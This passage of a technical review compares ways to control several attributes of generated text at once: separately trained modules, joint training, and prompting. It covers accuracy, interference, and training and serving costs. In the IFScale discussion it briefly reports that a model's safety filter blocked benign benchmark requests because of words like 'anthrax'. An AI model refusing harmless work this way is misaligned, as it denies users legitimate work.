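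The gates are fixed after training, so the "positive" module has the same gates whether it works alone or with three others. They also do not strictly limit the module's effect, because P can grow to compensate. A value of 50 in P with a gate of 0.1 still contributes 5. However, layers with larger values of P tended to have smaller gates, which suggests that training did use the gates to restrain the module.

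Huang and colleagues removed or moved parts of the method and measured accuracy with a sentiment and a cuisine both active:

| Version | Sentiment (%) | Cuisine (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.8 | 75.0 | 21.8 |
| No written description | 83.6 | 71.9 | 22.0 |
| Gates not limited to between 0 and 1 | 76.5 | 61.0 | 27.6 |
| Gates after the feed-forward part | 56.7 | 32.5 | 36.7 |

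Limiting the gates clearly improved the combined results, and their placement mattered even more. With the gates after the feed-forward part, cuisine control was no better than chance. But these are only combined scores, and without the accuracy of each altered module on its own, we can't tell whether the changes increased interference or made the modules themselves worse.

Prompt Gating lost 11 points on sentiment and 8 on cuisine when both modules were active, while Tailor, the soft-prompt system in the same test, lost 8 and 10. Their average losses were almost equal, so Prompt Gating, much like Prior CTG, ended up ahead mainly because its modules were more accurate to begin with. It still lost far less than ordinary prefixes, which dropped 37 points on sentiment.

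The method did especially well in translation. With all its modules attached, the translations included 85.3% of the required words, compared with 89.9% for the word module alone, and translation quality barely changed, from 37.1 to 36.8 BLEU. Performance dropped far more with LoRA modules in the same test.

### From one condition to four

Huang and colleagues extended the restaurant test to four active conditions. They don't report joint success, so the last column gives the product of the separate accuracies, an estimate that assumes failures on different conditions are independent.

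| Active conditions (N) | Sentiment (%) | Cuisine (%) | Tense (%) | Required words (%) | Joint success if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.7 | 83.0 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| 2 | 84.8 | 75.0 | n/a | n/a | 64 |
| 3 | 76.9 | 62.7 | 62.2 | n/a | 30 |
| 4 | 75.3 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 54.5 | 15 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that adding the fourth condition lowered scores on the existing conditions by at most 2.2 points. Over the whole range, though, sentiment and cuisine each lost about 20 points. Ordinary prefixes did far worse, but the system still isn't reliable, since it meets all four requests in only roughly one text out of seven.

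Even that estimate may be too high. The score for required words counts individual words, and a request could contain up to three, so the share of texts with every required word would be lower than 54.5%. But joint success could be higher than 15% if the failures tend to occur in the same texts.

The last step may be small because the fourth condition, a list of words, conflicts less with sentiment and cuisine than tense does, so interference may not be leveling off. Adding the words third and the tense fourth would help show whether the number of modules matters or only which modules they are.

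Much of the accuracy lost with two conditions was on positive reviews. Accuracy on "positive" fell from 91.7% when sentiment was the only condition to 75.3% when a cuisine was added, while "negative" fell only from 99.7% to 94.3%. The jointly trained Multi CTG had the same problem in this test. Its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 56.3% on "positive" but stayed near 98% on "negative". Liu and colleagues note that negative reviews dominate when Yelp reviews are sorted by both sentiment and type of food. This imbalance may partly explain the drop on "positive", though Huang and colleagues balanced the number of examples for each single label.

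With three conditions, Multi CTG scored 65.3% on sentiment, 55.8% on cuisine and 54.3% on tense, all below Prompt Gating, so joint training doesn't guarantee better results than separate training. Multi CTG's settings for balancing the conditions strongly affected its accuracy here, and Huang and colleagues had to search for good values.

They acknowledge that each added module will always cause some loss, which limits how many can work together. They consider this acceptable because most requests involve no more than four or five conditions, although by their own figures four is already difficult.

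### Acting only on some tokens

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, used gates that respond to the text. Their modules are steering vectors θ, and each one's gate depends on the hidden state h of the current token:

new h = h + G₁(h)θ₁ + … + G_T(h)θ_T, with G_t(h) = σ(w_t · h + b_t)

When a user asks how immigration has harmed the job market, the word "harmed" should open the gate of the bias-reducing vector, while "the" should leave it almost closed. If the vectors for different conditions act on different tokens, they have fewer chances to interfere with each other.

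Training penalizes opening a gate on text that already has the desired quality, and opening many gates at once. These penalties can't switch a vector off completely, because σ never reaches zero. A third penalty, the squared cosine similarity between each pair of vectors, pushes them towards right angles. Finally, the software rescales the new hidden state to the length of the original, which prevents the kind of overshoot that summed LoRA modules can cause. For example, if two vectors would increase the length from 10 to 12, it multiplies the result by 10/12.

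On questions that test truthfulness, bias and toxicity, the method improved average accuracy by 3% over earlier steering and fine-tuning methods. In a test of helpfulness, correctness and coherence, a judge preferred its answers to those of the best rival steering method 55.8% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. These modest gains are for the whole method, including joint training, so they don't show how much the gates or orthogonality contribute. In the image-generation test by Zhang and colleagues, making separately trained modules orthogonal helped little.

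The conditions also differ from those in the review and news tests. A developer normally wants every answer to be truthful and unbiased, whereas sentiment and topic change from one request to the next. Because Nguyen and colleagues train all the vectors together, adding one may mean retraining the rest. A developer could perhaps freeze the old vectors and train the new one at right angles to them, but the training would also have to account for the old vectors' effects on the hidden state.

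Token-level gates work better on some models than on others. *GAPS* (2026) measured how much general knowledge two models kept while steering suppressed a concept. On Gemma 3 4B, two gating methods left the model's knowledge almost intact, whereas steering every token damaged it badly at high strength. On Qwen 3 1.7B, one of these methods preserved less knowledge than steering every token when the steering was strong. Adding gates for individual numbers within the hidden state helped on Qwen but made no difference on Gemma in this test.

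A fair test of a gate has to keep everything else the same. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), which targets toxicity, fear and sadness, fixes the steering vector, layer, strength and total amount of steering, and varies only which tokens are steered. Repeating this test with two conditions active would show whether choosing which tokens to steer reduces interference between modules.

### Leaving out irrelevant modules

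When a system stores hundreds of modules, it can avoid some interference by attaching only those that suit the current input. *LoRA on the Go* does this without any extra training. It attaches all 260 of its LoRA modules for one run through the input, and scores each by the size of its output in the last layer:

sᵢ = ‖sᵢ′BᵢAᵢh‖

Here h is the hidden state entering that layer at the last token, and sᵢ′ is the module's usual scale. The software keeps the 20 modules with the highest scores and averages their outputs, weighting each by its share of the total score.

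Using the wrong module can lower accuracy. In one check, a LoRA module trained on school mathematics raised accuracy on such problems from 3.8% to 14.6%, while one trained on medical questions lowered it to 2.4%. Selection should help most in cases like this. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a different measure for each type of task.

| Type of task | No module | Top-ranked module only | 20 modules, equal weights | 20 modules, weighted by score |
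|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 27.3 | 43.3 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| Translation | 24.5 | 23.3 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Text from structured data | 46.4 | 40.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Factual questions | 40.4 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 34.0 | 35.8 | 33.0 | 35.9 |

Weighting modules by score beat weighting them equally on every type of task. But in the paper's own results, the top-ranked module alone was 5 points ahead of the weighted combination of 20 on the reasoning puzzles and practically tied with it on sentence pairs, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that several modules consistently beat one.

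The size of a module's output is also an imperfect sign of relevance, because a module with unusually large weights can score highly on any input. In the tests by Aharon and colleagues, the Llama 3 module that damaged Llama 3.1 had a much larger weight change than the others, so this method might well have selected it. When *LoRA on the Go* tested the method with some deliberately undertrained modules, 80% of the modules selected were well trained. But an undertrained module usually has small weights, which makes it easier to reject than one whose weights are too large.

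For controlled writing, selection helps mainly when the number of stored conditions, K, is large. A user who asks for a positive sports story has already identified the two relevant modules, and both have to stay active. Selection can exclude the other 258, but it can't stop these two from interfering with each other.

### Repairing the text afterwards

A system can check and correct the finished text instead of preventing interference. *C3TG* first drafts text by multiplying the next-word probabilities of several versions of Llama 2, each fine-tuned for one attribute. Classifiers then score the draft, and a language model writes instructions for up to three rounds of rewriting, for example to increase the humour slightly while keeping the theme of courage.

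The difficulty is that fixing one attribute can spoil another. *C3TG* therefore tries to reduce

E = Σ αᵢ |Cᵢ(x) − Tᵢ| + Σ βⱼ |Cⱼ(x) − Cⱼ(x_prev)|

The first sum measures how far the new text x is from the requested strength T of each attribute, according to the classifiers C. The second sum measures how much the other attributes have changed since the previous draft. The weights α and β set how much each attribute counts. If a rewrite brings joy 0.3 closer to its target but shifts formality by 0.4, then with equal weights E goes up, which is a reason to revise the text again.

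Rewriting raised accuracy on short everyday stories from 65.2% to 90.4%. Leaving out the second sum, which protects the other attributes, reduced accuracy to 78.5%. In a test that requested both fear and joy, the average distance from the targets was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for a prompted language model. This comparison favours *C3TG* because its rewriting is designed to reduce that distance. Human raters gave the rewritten everyday stories almost the same score as prompted ones for matching the requested attributes (4.74 against 4.73 out of 5), but found the rewritten ones more fluent.

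Rewriting could also follow any of the other remedies, since it needs only the text and a set of classifiers. But some drafts are too broken for it to repair. When *C3TG* used rewriting without its controlled first draft, accuracy was only 59.4%.

### Combinations missing from training

A combination can be new to a system even when its training data included similar texts. Multi CTG's training data had no news stories labelled for both topic and sentiment, but many of the stories were clearly positive or negative. Its search depends on such texts to find where the regions meet. MAGIC needs fewer of them, but one of its penalties still compares artificial points with real examples of the same combination. The separately trained restaurant modules had a similar advantage, because a review labelled only as positive may well describe Mexican food.

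A stricter test removes every text with a particular combination from the training data. In the restaurant example, a developer could withhold all positive reviews of Mexican food in the past tense. The training data would still include "positive" in five other combinations, "Mexican" in three and "past" in five. Zhong and colleagues ran this kind of test and found that existing systems generally controlled text less accurately for the withheld combinations than for those in the training data.

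Some of that difference may come from the combinations themselves, since positive business news is harder for many systems than negative business news. Training one copy of the system with a combination and another without it, then testing both on that combination, would show how much of the difference comes from its absence in training rather than its difficulty.

Separate training has no such gap between familiar and unfamiliar combinations, because all of them are new to the modules. This can weaken control even with only two conditions, as when Prompt Gating fell from 95.7% to 84.8% on sentiment. A little joint training, like that behind Radevski and colleagues' "and" vector, may be a compromise. The vector helped with unfamiliar combinations of conditions such as language and length, but it is not yet known whether it would help with a pair like "positive" and "business".

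## Training, storage and running costs as conditions are added

Adding a condition takes less training with separately trained modules than with joint training. But running the modules also takes server time, and someone has to label the data and test the combinations.

### Cost formulas for four designs

Let c be the cost of training on one condition's data, s the size of a module and S the size of the frozen model. As before, K is the number of stored conditions. V is the number of full combinations, and v is the number of values in the aspect that gains a new value.

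| Design | Initial training | Storage | Training to add one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module per condition | Kc | S + Ks | c |
| One shared module | Kc | S + s | (K + 1)c |
| Separate modules, trained jointly | Kc | S + Ks | (K + 1)c |
| One module per combination | Vc | S + Vs | (V/v)c |

These formulas assume that training time is proportional to the amount of data and that a combination needs as many examples as a single condition. A shared module may also have to be larger than s. For the restaurant example, with 7 conditions and 12 combinations, they give:

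| Design | Modules | Initial training | Adding a fourth cuisine | Adding an aspect with two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module per condition | 7 | 7c | c | 2c |
| One shared module | 1 | 7c | 8c | 9c |
| Separate modules, trained jointly | 7 | 7c | 8c | 9c |
| One module per combination | 12 | 12c | 4c | 24c |

The gap widens when conditions are added one at a time. Growing from 7 to 20 conditions requires 13c with separate modules. A shared module requires 8c + 9c + … + 20c, or 182c, if the developer retrains it after every addition, but only 20c if they add all 13 conditions together.

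Using a separate module for each combination avoids interference because only one module is active at a time, but each module needs training texts labelled for all three aspects. The 12 modules also cover only requests that specify all three aspects, not all 35 requests possible when users can leave some aspects open.

Storage matters less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also counts total storage as one base model plus N small modules. At 16 bits per number, the rank-16 LoRA module from the earlier size comparison takes up about 34 megabytes, and a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. Seven modules therefore add 235 megabytes and twelve add 403 megabytes, while twelve fully fine-tuned models would need 168 gigabytes.

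### Measured training times

PPVAE, a 2019 system, uses a separate small mapping network for each label. Duan and colleagues trained each network in 64 seconds on a single GTX 1080 graphics card, after spending 1.2 hours training the auto-encoder that all the networks share. Two older systems that learn their labels together took 1.4 and 3.5 hours to train, and would need full retraining for each new label.

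A mapping network has 0.34% as many weights as the auto-encoder, so about 294 of them have as many weights as one fully retrained model. Duan and colleagues thought so many conditions were impossible in practice, but servers can now hold thousands of LoRA modules, although most of these adapt a model to a task or a customer rather than to a label such as "positive". The size ratio has changed little, since 417 of the rank-16 modules would take up as much space as the 7-billion-weight model.

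Measured in training time, PPVAE's advantage can end with far fewer labels. The faster of the two older systems trained in 1.4 hours, in which PPVAE could train about 79 mapping networks, or only 11 if the 1.2 hours for its auto-encoder are included. This assumes that the developer knows all the labels in advance and that the older system takes no longer to train with a longer list. If the labels arrive separately, PPVAE keeps its advantage however many there are, because each one adds about a minute to its training time and another 1.4 hours to the older system's.

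PCAE, which trains one shared module for all the labels, trained faster than PPVAE in a 2022 comparison by Tu and colleagues. With 300 examples per label on a TITAN X card, PCAE took an average of 37 seconds and PPVAE took 56. Tu and colleagues had unfrozen PPVAE's decoder, which probably slowed it down. This advantage applies only to the first training run, because PCAE has to train on all the labels again when one is added.

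In their 2022 restaurant-review tests, Huang and colleagues reported training times as the number of controlled aspects grew, with all training run on one RTX 3090 card. Adding tense to a system that already controlled sentiment and cuisine took 6.3 hours with gated prompts, 6.4 with prefixes and 30.1 with the jointly trained Multi CTG.

By the formulas, joint training on seven conditions should take 3.5 times as long as separate training on the two new ones, but the measured ratio is 4.8. Size may explain some of the difference, because Multi CTG trains 866 million parameters and a gated module trains 2.56 million. The 30.1 hours also may not be specific to three aspects, since Huang and colleagues list the same figure as Multi CTG's average training time for a single aspect.

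A fourth aspect, required keywords, took only 2.0 hours to train with gated prompts and 2.8 with prefixes. Each module trains alone, so its training time depends on its own condition, not on how many modules already exist. Tense probably took longer because it has several values, while a single module can handle any keyword.

### Running several modules on one text

When N modules are active and run separately, the time to write one token is roughly

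T = T₀ + Nt

where T₀ is the frozen model's own time and t is the time for one module. Lorandi and Belz describe this linear growth for summed or averaged LoRA outputs. The slope can be shallow, because only the small modules run N times. A rank-16 module adds 0.8% to the arithmetic for a square matrix of width 4,096, so three add about 2.3%. The actual delay is usually longer, since the GPU must also fetch the extra matrices and start more operations.

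A developer who always wants the same conditions can merge the LoRA updates beforehand, which reduces T to T₀ for any N. But storage then grows with the number of combinations again. Merged models for all 12 restaurant combinations take up 168 gigabytes. Each user-chosen mixture, such as 25% sports and 75% business, would need another copy.

A server can instead keep one copy of the model and merge updates into it, swapping them as needed. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *S-LoRA* with Llama-7B on an A10G GPU. Merging was faster than running the modules separately when all requests used the same module, but slower when requests used more than two, because the GPU was underused during each switch.

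Soft prompts and prefixes can't be merged into the model's weights, but they add little time. Huang and colleagues' system generated a sentence in 0.21 seconds with gated prompts, about the same as with ordinary soft prompts or prefixes. GeDi, which uses a second language model, took 1.20 seconds, and Multi CTG took 2.57 seconds, including its search.

In their 2026 re-evaluation, Lorandi and Belz timed larger and smaller models on the same tasks. The times below are in seconds per text. The prompted models received instructions without examples.

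| System | Frozen or prompted model | Memory (GB) | Sentiment only | Topic only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | GPT-2 medium | 1.5 | 37.4 | 11.7 | 14.6 |
| Multi CTG | GPT-2 medium | 6.5 | n/a | n/a | 7.9 |
| Prior CTG | GPT-2 medium | 6.6 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 3.5 |
| LLaMa2 70B | LLaMa2 70B | 137.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Falcon 40B | Falcon 40B | 83.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

PPLM took more than seven times as long as LLaMa2 to control both aspects because it makes repeated passes at every token, even though its frozen model is about 200 times smaller. However, LLaMa2 needs far more hardware. Its weights fill at least two 80-gigabyte GPUs, and running two for 1.9 seconds uses 3.9 GPU-seconds, slightly more than Prior CTG uses on one GPU.

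This table can't be used to estimate how much time each condition adds. PPLM was faster with two conditions than with sentiment alone, probably because its settings differed between the tasks. Prior CTG became about ten times slower when combining conditions. A second condition added almost no time for the prompted models, since it only makes the instruction a few words longer.

### Thousands of modules on one server

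A busy server generates many texts at once in a batch, and different users may want different modules. Its speed therefore depends on D, the number of different modules the current batch uses, as well as on K and N.

Early servers ran a separate operation for each request's module, which left much of the GPU idle, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). The Punica system combined these operations into one, and the dLoRA system switches between merged and separate modules as demand changes.

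Sheng and colleagues designed S-LoRA to hold far more modules than fit on a GPU. It keeps them all in main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch uses. The GPU does the frozen model's calculation, xW, for the whole batch together, then adds each request's own update, xAB. To hide the copying delay, the software uses the queue to fetch the next batch's modules early. It also divides the GPU's free memory into small pages that can hold either module weights or the keys and values of texts in progress, so it doesn't have to reserve separate space for each.

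On one 80-gigabyte A100 running Llama-7B with rank-8 modules, S-LoRA handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 modules and 7.61 with 2,000. A server that kept a separate merged copy of the model for each module handled 2.04 with 5 modules and ran out of memory at 100. When the ranks varied from 8 to 64, S-LoRA slowed by about 10%, from 7.48 requests per second with 5 modules to 6.71 with 2,000.

Throughput falls so little because adding modules (a larger K) doesn't necessarily increase the number of different modules used in a batch (D). GPU memory limits how many texts fit in a batch, and several of those texts use the same popular modules. In most of the tests, throughput stopped falling once there were about 100 modules.

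Raising D itself slows generation. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a recent version of vLLM, a widely used server program, on an H100 GPU with 256 requests in the batch. Going from 8 different modules to 128 raised the time per token from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for a 3-billion-weight model, and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds for a 7-billion-weight one.

Much of this delay came from the software. For each module, vLLM set aside enough GPU work for all 256 requests, even if only ten used it. Reserving only what each module needed raised throughput 2.3 to 2.4 times with 128 modules in use. Li and colleagues also switched some modules off partway through the answer, which increased the gain to 2.6 to 3.0 times but lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points.

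Switching the module off early may be riskier for control than for the tasks tested. Those were mathematics, database queries, and medical and science questions, where the first few words can settle how the answer continues. A review that opens positively might stay positive or drift back to the frozen model's usual tone.

Separate modules keep D at 7 or below in the restaurant system, even if a batch contains all 35 possible requests. With one module per request type, D could reach 35. But the separate design attaches up to three modules to each text, whereas Sheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues attached one in their tests, so their results don't show how fast a server would be with N = 3.

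### What compression changes

Quantisation shrinks the frozen model but not the modules. At 4 bits per weight, the 7-billion-weight model takes up 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14, so 104 of the 16-bit modules match its size instead of 417. Merging becomes awkward because the server has to round the merged weights to 4 bits again, which can erase part of a small update. Running the modules separately avoids this loss.

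The modules' share of the running time also grows as the base model gets faster. *EpiLoRA* (2026) reduces their overhead on models with compressed weights by building the LoRA calculation into the main matrix multiplication. With 32 users, each with a rank-64 module, it exceeded vLLM's best throughput by 5% to 9% on seven of nine combinations of GPU and model.

Compressing the modules can help when hundreds of them compete for GPU memory with the texts being generated. Compression in *LoRAForge* (2026) raised throughput 1.59 times on one type of GPU and 1.92 times on another. The paper also found that lowering the rank alone does not increase speed proportionally.

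### Labels, tests and new base models

Labelled data can require more resources than training. Duan and colleagues used 200 texts per condition, while Huang and colleagues used 30,000, or 210,000 for seven conditions. The classifiers that judge the results also need labels, often more than the modules do. Huang and colleagues drew 1.38 million training sentences for their sentiment classifier and 1.5 million for their cuisine classifier, though some were probably repeats.

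Testing grows with the product even when training grows with the sum. If users may leave aspects open, the number of possible requests is

(v₁ + 1) × (v₂ + 1) × … − 1

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the numbers of values in each aspect. A fourth cuisine raises the total from 35 to 44, and a new aspect with two values raises it to 107. At 400 texts per request, the fourth cuisine needs one new module but 3,600 new test texts, and the new aspect needs two modules and 28,800 texts.

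Generating the original 14,000 texts would take about 50 minutes at the speed of gated prompts, or 57 hours at PPLM's speed for two aspects. One person checking the texts at 20 seconds each would need 78 hours to read them all once.

A developer choosing which modules to combine has even more to test, because there are 2ᵐ − m − 1 ways to choose two or more of m modules. Lorandi and Belz had five single-dataset modules, which give 26 sets for each combination rule, and tested only some of them.

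A developer who replaces the base model has to repeat most of this work, because a LoRA module or prefix fits the hidden states of one model. Lorandi and Belz call modules that work across different models "far from realisable" at present. They trained seven modules for each of three models and trained each one three times, for a total of 63 runs, not counting the search for good settings.

Replacing the language model also removes much of the advantage of training modules separately. By the formulas, moving the restaurant system to a new model takes 7c of training, whether it has seven modules or one shared module. If the developer changes models more often than labels, it matters little that separate modules need less training to add an eighth condition.

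Developers can reuse some guide models when they replace the base model. GeDi's small language model can steer a new base model with the same vocabulary, and a PPLM word list needs no retraining. Developers would still have to repeat the tests, because the same guidance may be too weak or too strong for the new model.

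## Whether prompting copes better with many conditions

A developer can write the conditions into the prompt instead of using modules, as in "Write a positive review of a Mexican restaurant in the past tense." An extra condition takes a few more words and no training. This was hardly an option with the models early plug-in systems used, such as GPT-2, because they were not trained to follow instructions. Later models are, and the prompted LLaMa2 70B in Lorandi and Belz's re-evaluation came within six points of the best specialised system on joint success.

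Prompting rules out interference between modules, since there are none. It doesn't stop one condition from making another harder to meet.

### Two styles in one prompt

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested three instruction-following models with 11 to 14 billion weights. They paired humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. They prompted the models to express each concept at a level from 0 (absent) to 4 (as strong as possible). The models wrote arguments, stories and descriptions of structured data, with 75 test cases for each task.

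For each case, a model wrote five texts, one per level. GPT-4.1 compared the texts two at a time, in both orders, and chose the one that showed more of the concept. Labroo and colleagues turned these choices into a ranking and measured how well it matched the requested order:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is 5, and d is the difference between a text's requested and achieved rank. A perfect order scores 1, a random order scores 0 on average, and swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.90. In the two-concept test, the second concept stayed at one level while the first varied, and the score is an average over all five levels of the second. The results for stories were:

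| Concept scored | Also requested | Llama-11B, alone | Llama-11B, together | Gemma-12B, alone | Gemma-12B, together | Qwen-14B, alone | Qwen-14B, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | Persuasiveness | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Persuasiveness | Humour | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Clarity | Politeness | 0.45 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Politeness | Clarity | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

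Formality and assertiveness combined more easily, and neither lost more than 0.16 in stories. Across all six concepts and three tasks, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.45 for Llama, from 0.89 to 0.71 for Gemma and from 0.91 to 0.83 for Qwen.

Llama's loss of control over humour can't come from a contradiction in the request, because Qwen controlled humour almost as well under the same request as when humour was the only condition. The models are close in size, so differences in their training are a more likely cause. Clarity and politeness seem more likely to conflict, since all three models lost some control over clarity, though Qwen kept most of it.

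Labroo and colleagues also let the level of the second concept vary at random among the five texts. For clarity in stories, with politeness as the second concept, this lowered Gemma's score only from 0.35 to 0.29. Most of Gemma's loss therefore came from adding politeness to the prompt, not from varying the requested level.

These correlations aren't comparable with control accuracy, because a model can order five texts correctly from least to most funny and still make all of them funnier than requested. Clarity was also a poor target in some tasks. In arguments, Llama scored −0.02 on clarity even when it was the only condition, so there was no control for added conditions to weaken.

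Developers can still use prompts to check modules. If a frozen model meets two conditions when a prompt states them, but fails when two modules impose them, the conditions are compatible and the modules probably caused the failure. If the prompt fails too, trying a stronger model can help show whether the conditions contradict each other or are just hard to meet together.

### From two styles to thousands of words

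Tests with far more conditions mostly use rules that software can check. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. Given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

Newer models passed that limit in less than a year. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, re-ran the test in May 2026 (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*). The new models reached 100% at 500 words, so Arize extended the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro included a little more than half at 2,000.

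Some failures at the top of the range had little to do with losing track of the list. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced almost no report. Claude's safety filter blocked some requests, apparently because the vocabulary contained combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide".

The IFScale score is the average share of requested words that a report includes, so it doesn't measure how often a report includes all of them. A report with 99% of 5,000 requested words is missing 50, so it fails the request as a whole.

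Required words are also unusually easy conditions to combine. The model needs only one sentence to use "logistics", and a longer report has room for more words. But humour and formality both have to last through the whole text, and they depend on the same choices of wording. Success with a hundred required words is therefore weak evidence that a model can maintain three styles at once.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on mixes of 36 types of condition, with 1 to 12 active at a time. The table gives success rates for some of them, averaged over the models.

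| Condition | Alone (%) | Over the whole test, with 1 to 12 conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98 | 90 |
| Include given words | 98 | 80 |
| Use a bullet list | 99 | 67 |
| Write a set number of sentences | 100 | 54 |
| Write a set number of paragraphs | 100 | 40 |

All five conditions were easy to meet alone, but adding other conditions reduced success much more for those that require keeping count. Styles also have to be maintained throughout the text, so they may behave more like sentence counts than like required words. Vasileva's test can't confirm this because it includes no style conditions, such as humour or politeness.

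GPT-5.5 did best, but its joint success fell below 50% at seven conditions. Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. With eight conditions, the models met each one 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent within each model. If every model had a 41% chance of meeting each condition on every request, independent failures would put the rate of meeting all eight below 0.1%. The actual rate is higher mainly because models and requests differ, and the strongest models on the easiest requests account for most of the complete successes.

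The near-independence is also partly due to the design. Vasileva's software discarded combinations of conditions that no text could satisfy, rejecting about 98% of those it drew at 12 conditions, so the conditions that remained were unlikely to clash. Labroo and colleagues did not filter their styles this way, although they chose pairs that should in principle be independent.

Repeated attempts helped a little. With five tries per request, Claude 4.6 Opus first fell below 50% at five conditions instead of three. The gain was at most 22 points, compared with 54 if the attempts had been independent, so the same requests tended to fail again. Asking the model to plan first made no consistent difference.

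*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the number of rules. Each request for a short essay had the same five rules: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and no exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80.

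If failures are independent and all rules are equally hard, following all 10 rules 94% of the time means following each one 99.4% of the time, and 24% with 40 rules means 96.5% for each. Eliav also reports that with 80 rules, success was near zero even when counting only the original five, so the added words made those five harder to follow. The word limit may be part of the reason, since dozens of required words had to fit into a short essay. IFScale has no such limit, which may help explain why models did so much better there.

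### Prompts and modules at equal N

Direct comparisons of prompts with trained modules rarely go beyond one condition. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 500 concepts, one at a time, using two Gemma 2 models. It used the same three-part score, from 0 to 2, as the later *HyperSteer* study. Prompts averaged 0.89 and LoRA modules 0.62. The best trained method, which edits hidden states with small matrices, averaged 0.74. It tied with prompting on the 2-billion-weight model and fell well behind on the 9-billion one. A language model wrote the prompts. Each LoRA module had only 72 training examples, so more data might have narrowed the gap.

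Sparse autoencoders averaged only 0.17. They split hidden states into many features that a developer can turn up or down. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled the features better, which brought the score close to LoRA's but still below prompting's.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) improved the training instead. It trained modules to favor a response with the concept over one without it, or the reverse when the developer wants to suppress the concept. The figures for the two smaller models are averages over two sets of concepts.

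| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| LoRA module | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Steering vector | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |

The LoRA module beat the prompt only on the smallest model. Steering vectors and prompting both improved on larger models, but a gap of almost 0.3 remained between them at 27 billion weights.

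Radevski and colleagues provide the best comparison for more than one condition. Their system joins trained vectors with a vector for "and". They gave Qwen3-8B the same requests as written instructions, as trained vectors, as both together, and through merged LoRA modules. The harder requests include at least one of the four conditions they left out when training the "and" vector. The figures are joint success rates in percent.

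| Method | Two conditions | Two, harder | Three conditions | Three, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged LoRA modules | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Trained vectors with "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Vectors and instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

Prompting's lead over merged LoRA grew from 9 points with two conditions to 25 with three. Some of this may come from the merging method.

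The harder columns also help separate conflict between conditions from interference between modules. Written instructions lost 19 points on the harder pairs. They don't use the "and" vector, so leaving a condition out of the vector's training can't explain the loss, which must come from the conditions themselves. The LoRA modules didn't use the vector either, but they lost 37 points, so merging seems to have made difficult combinations worse.

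The vectors' advantage over instructions doesn't hold for every model. On harder requests with three conditions, the vectors did better on four of the seven models that Radevski and colleagues compared and worse on three. Using vectors and instructions together beat instructions alone on all seven. On Llama 3 8B, for example, adding the vectors raised joint success from 40.2% to 52.9%.

Radevski and colleagues also tried a fourth condition, formatting the answer as JSON. With vectors alone, the result depended heavily on the order of the conditions, while the combined method held up better. None of these comparisons goes beyond four conditions, so they don't show whether modules or prompts would do better with ten.

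### When to use which

Access to the model may decide whether a developer uses prompts or plug-in modules. A developer who can reach a model only through a text interface has to use prompts, because even guide models need the main model's next-token probabilities.

Prompts also suit conditions that change often. A developer can rewrite an instruction in a minute and move it to a new base model without retraining, although the new model still needs testing. The placement of instructions is worth testing too. In Eliav's tests with 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash.

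Radevski and colleagues' results suggest that if a prompt doesn't give strong enough control, adding a module to it is a better first step than replacing the prompt. Developers can also adjust a module's strength gradually. When software can check the conditions, regenerating texts that fail may be enough, though this multiplies the computation needed.

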